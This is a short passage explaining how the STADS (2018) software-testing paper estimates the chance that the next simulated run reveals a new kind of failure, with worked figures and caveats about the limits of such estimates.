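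*STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, proposes estimating the chance that the next test will reveal something new. One estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 random simulated runs show eight kinds of failure, three of them once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 0.3%. If the runs show no failures, the simulated failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Both figures describe random runs in the simulator, so they don't apply to an optimizing search, and they set no limit on failures that the simulator cannot produce.
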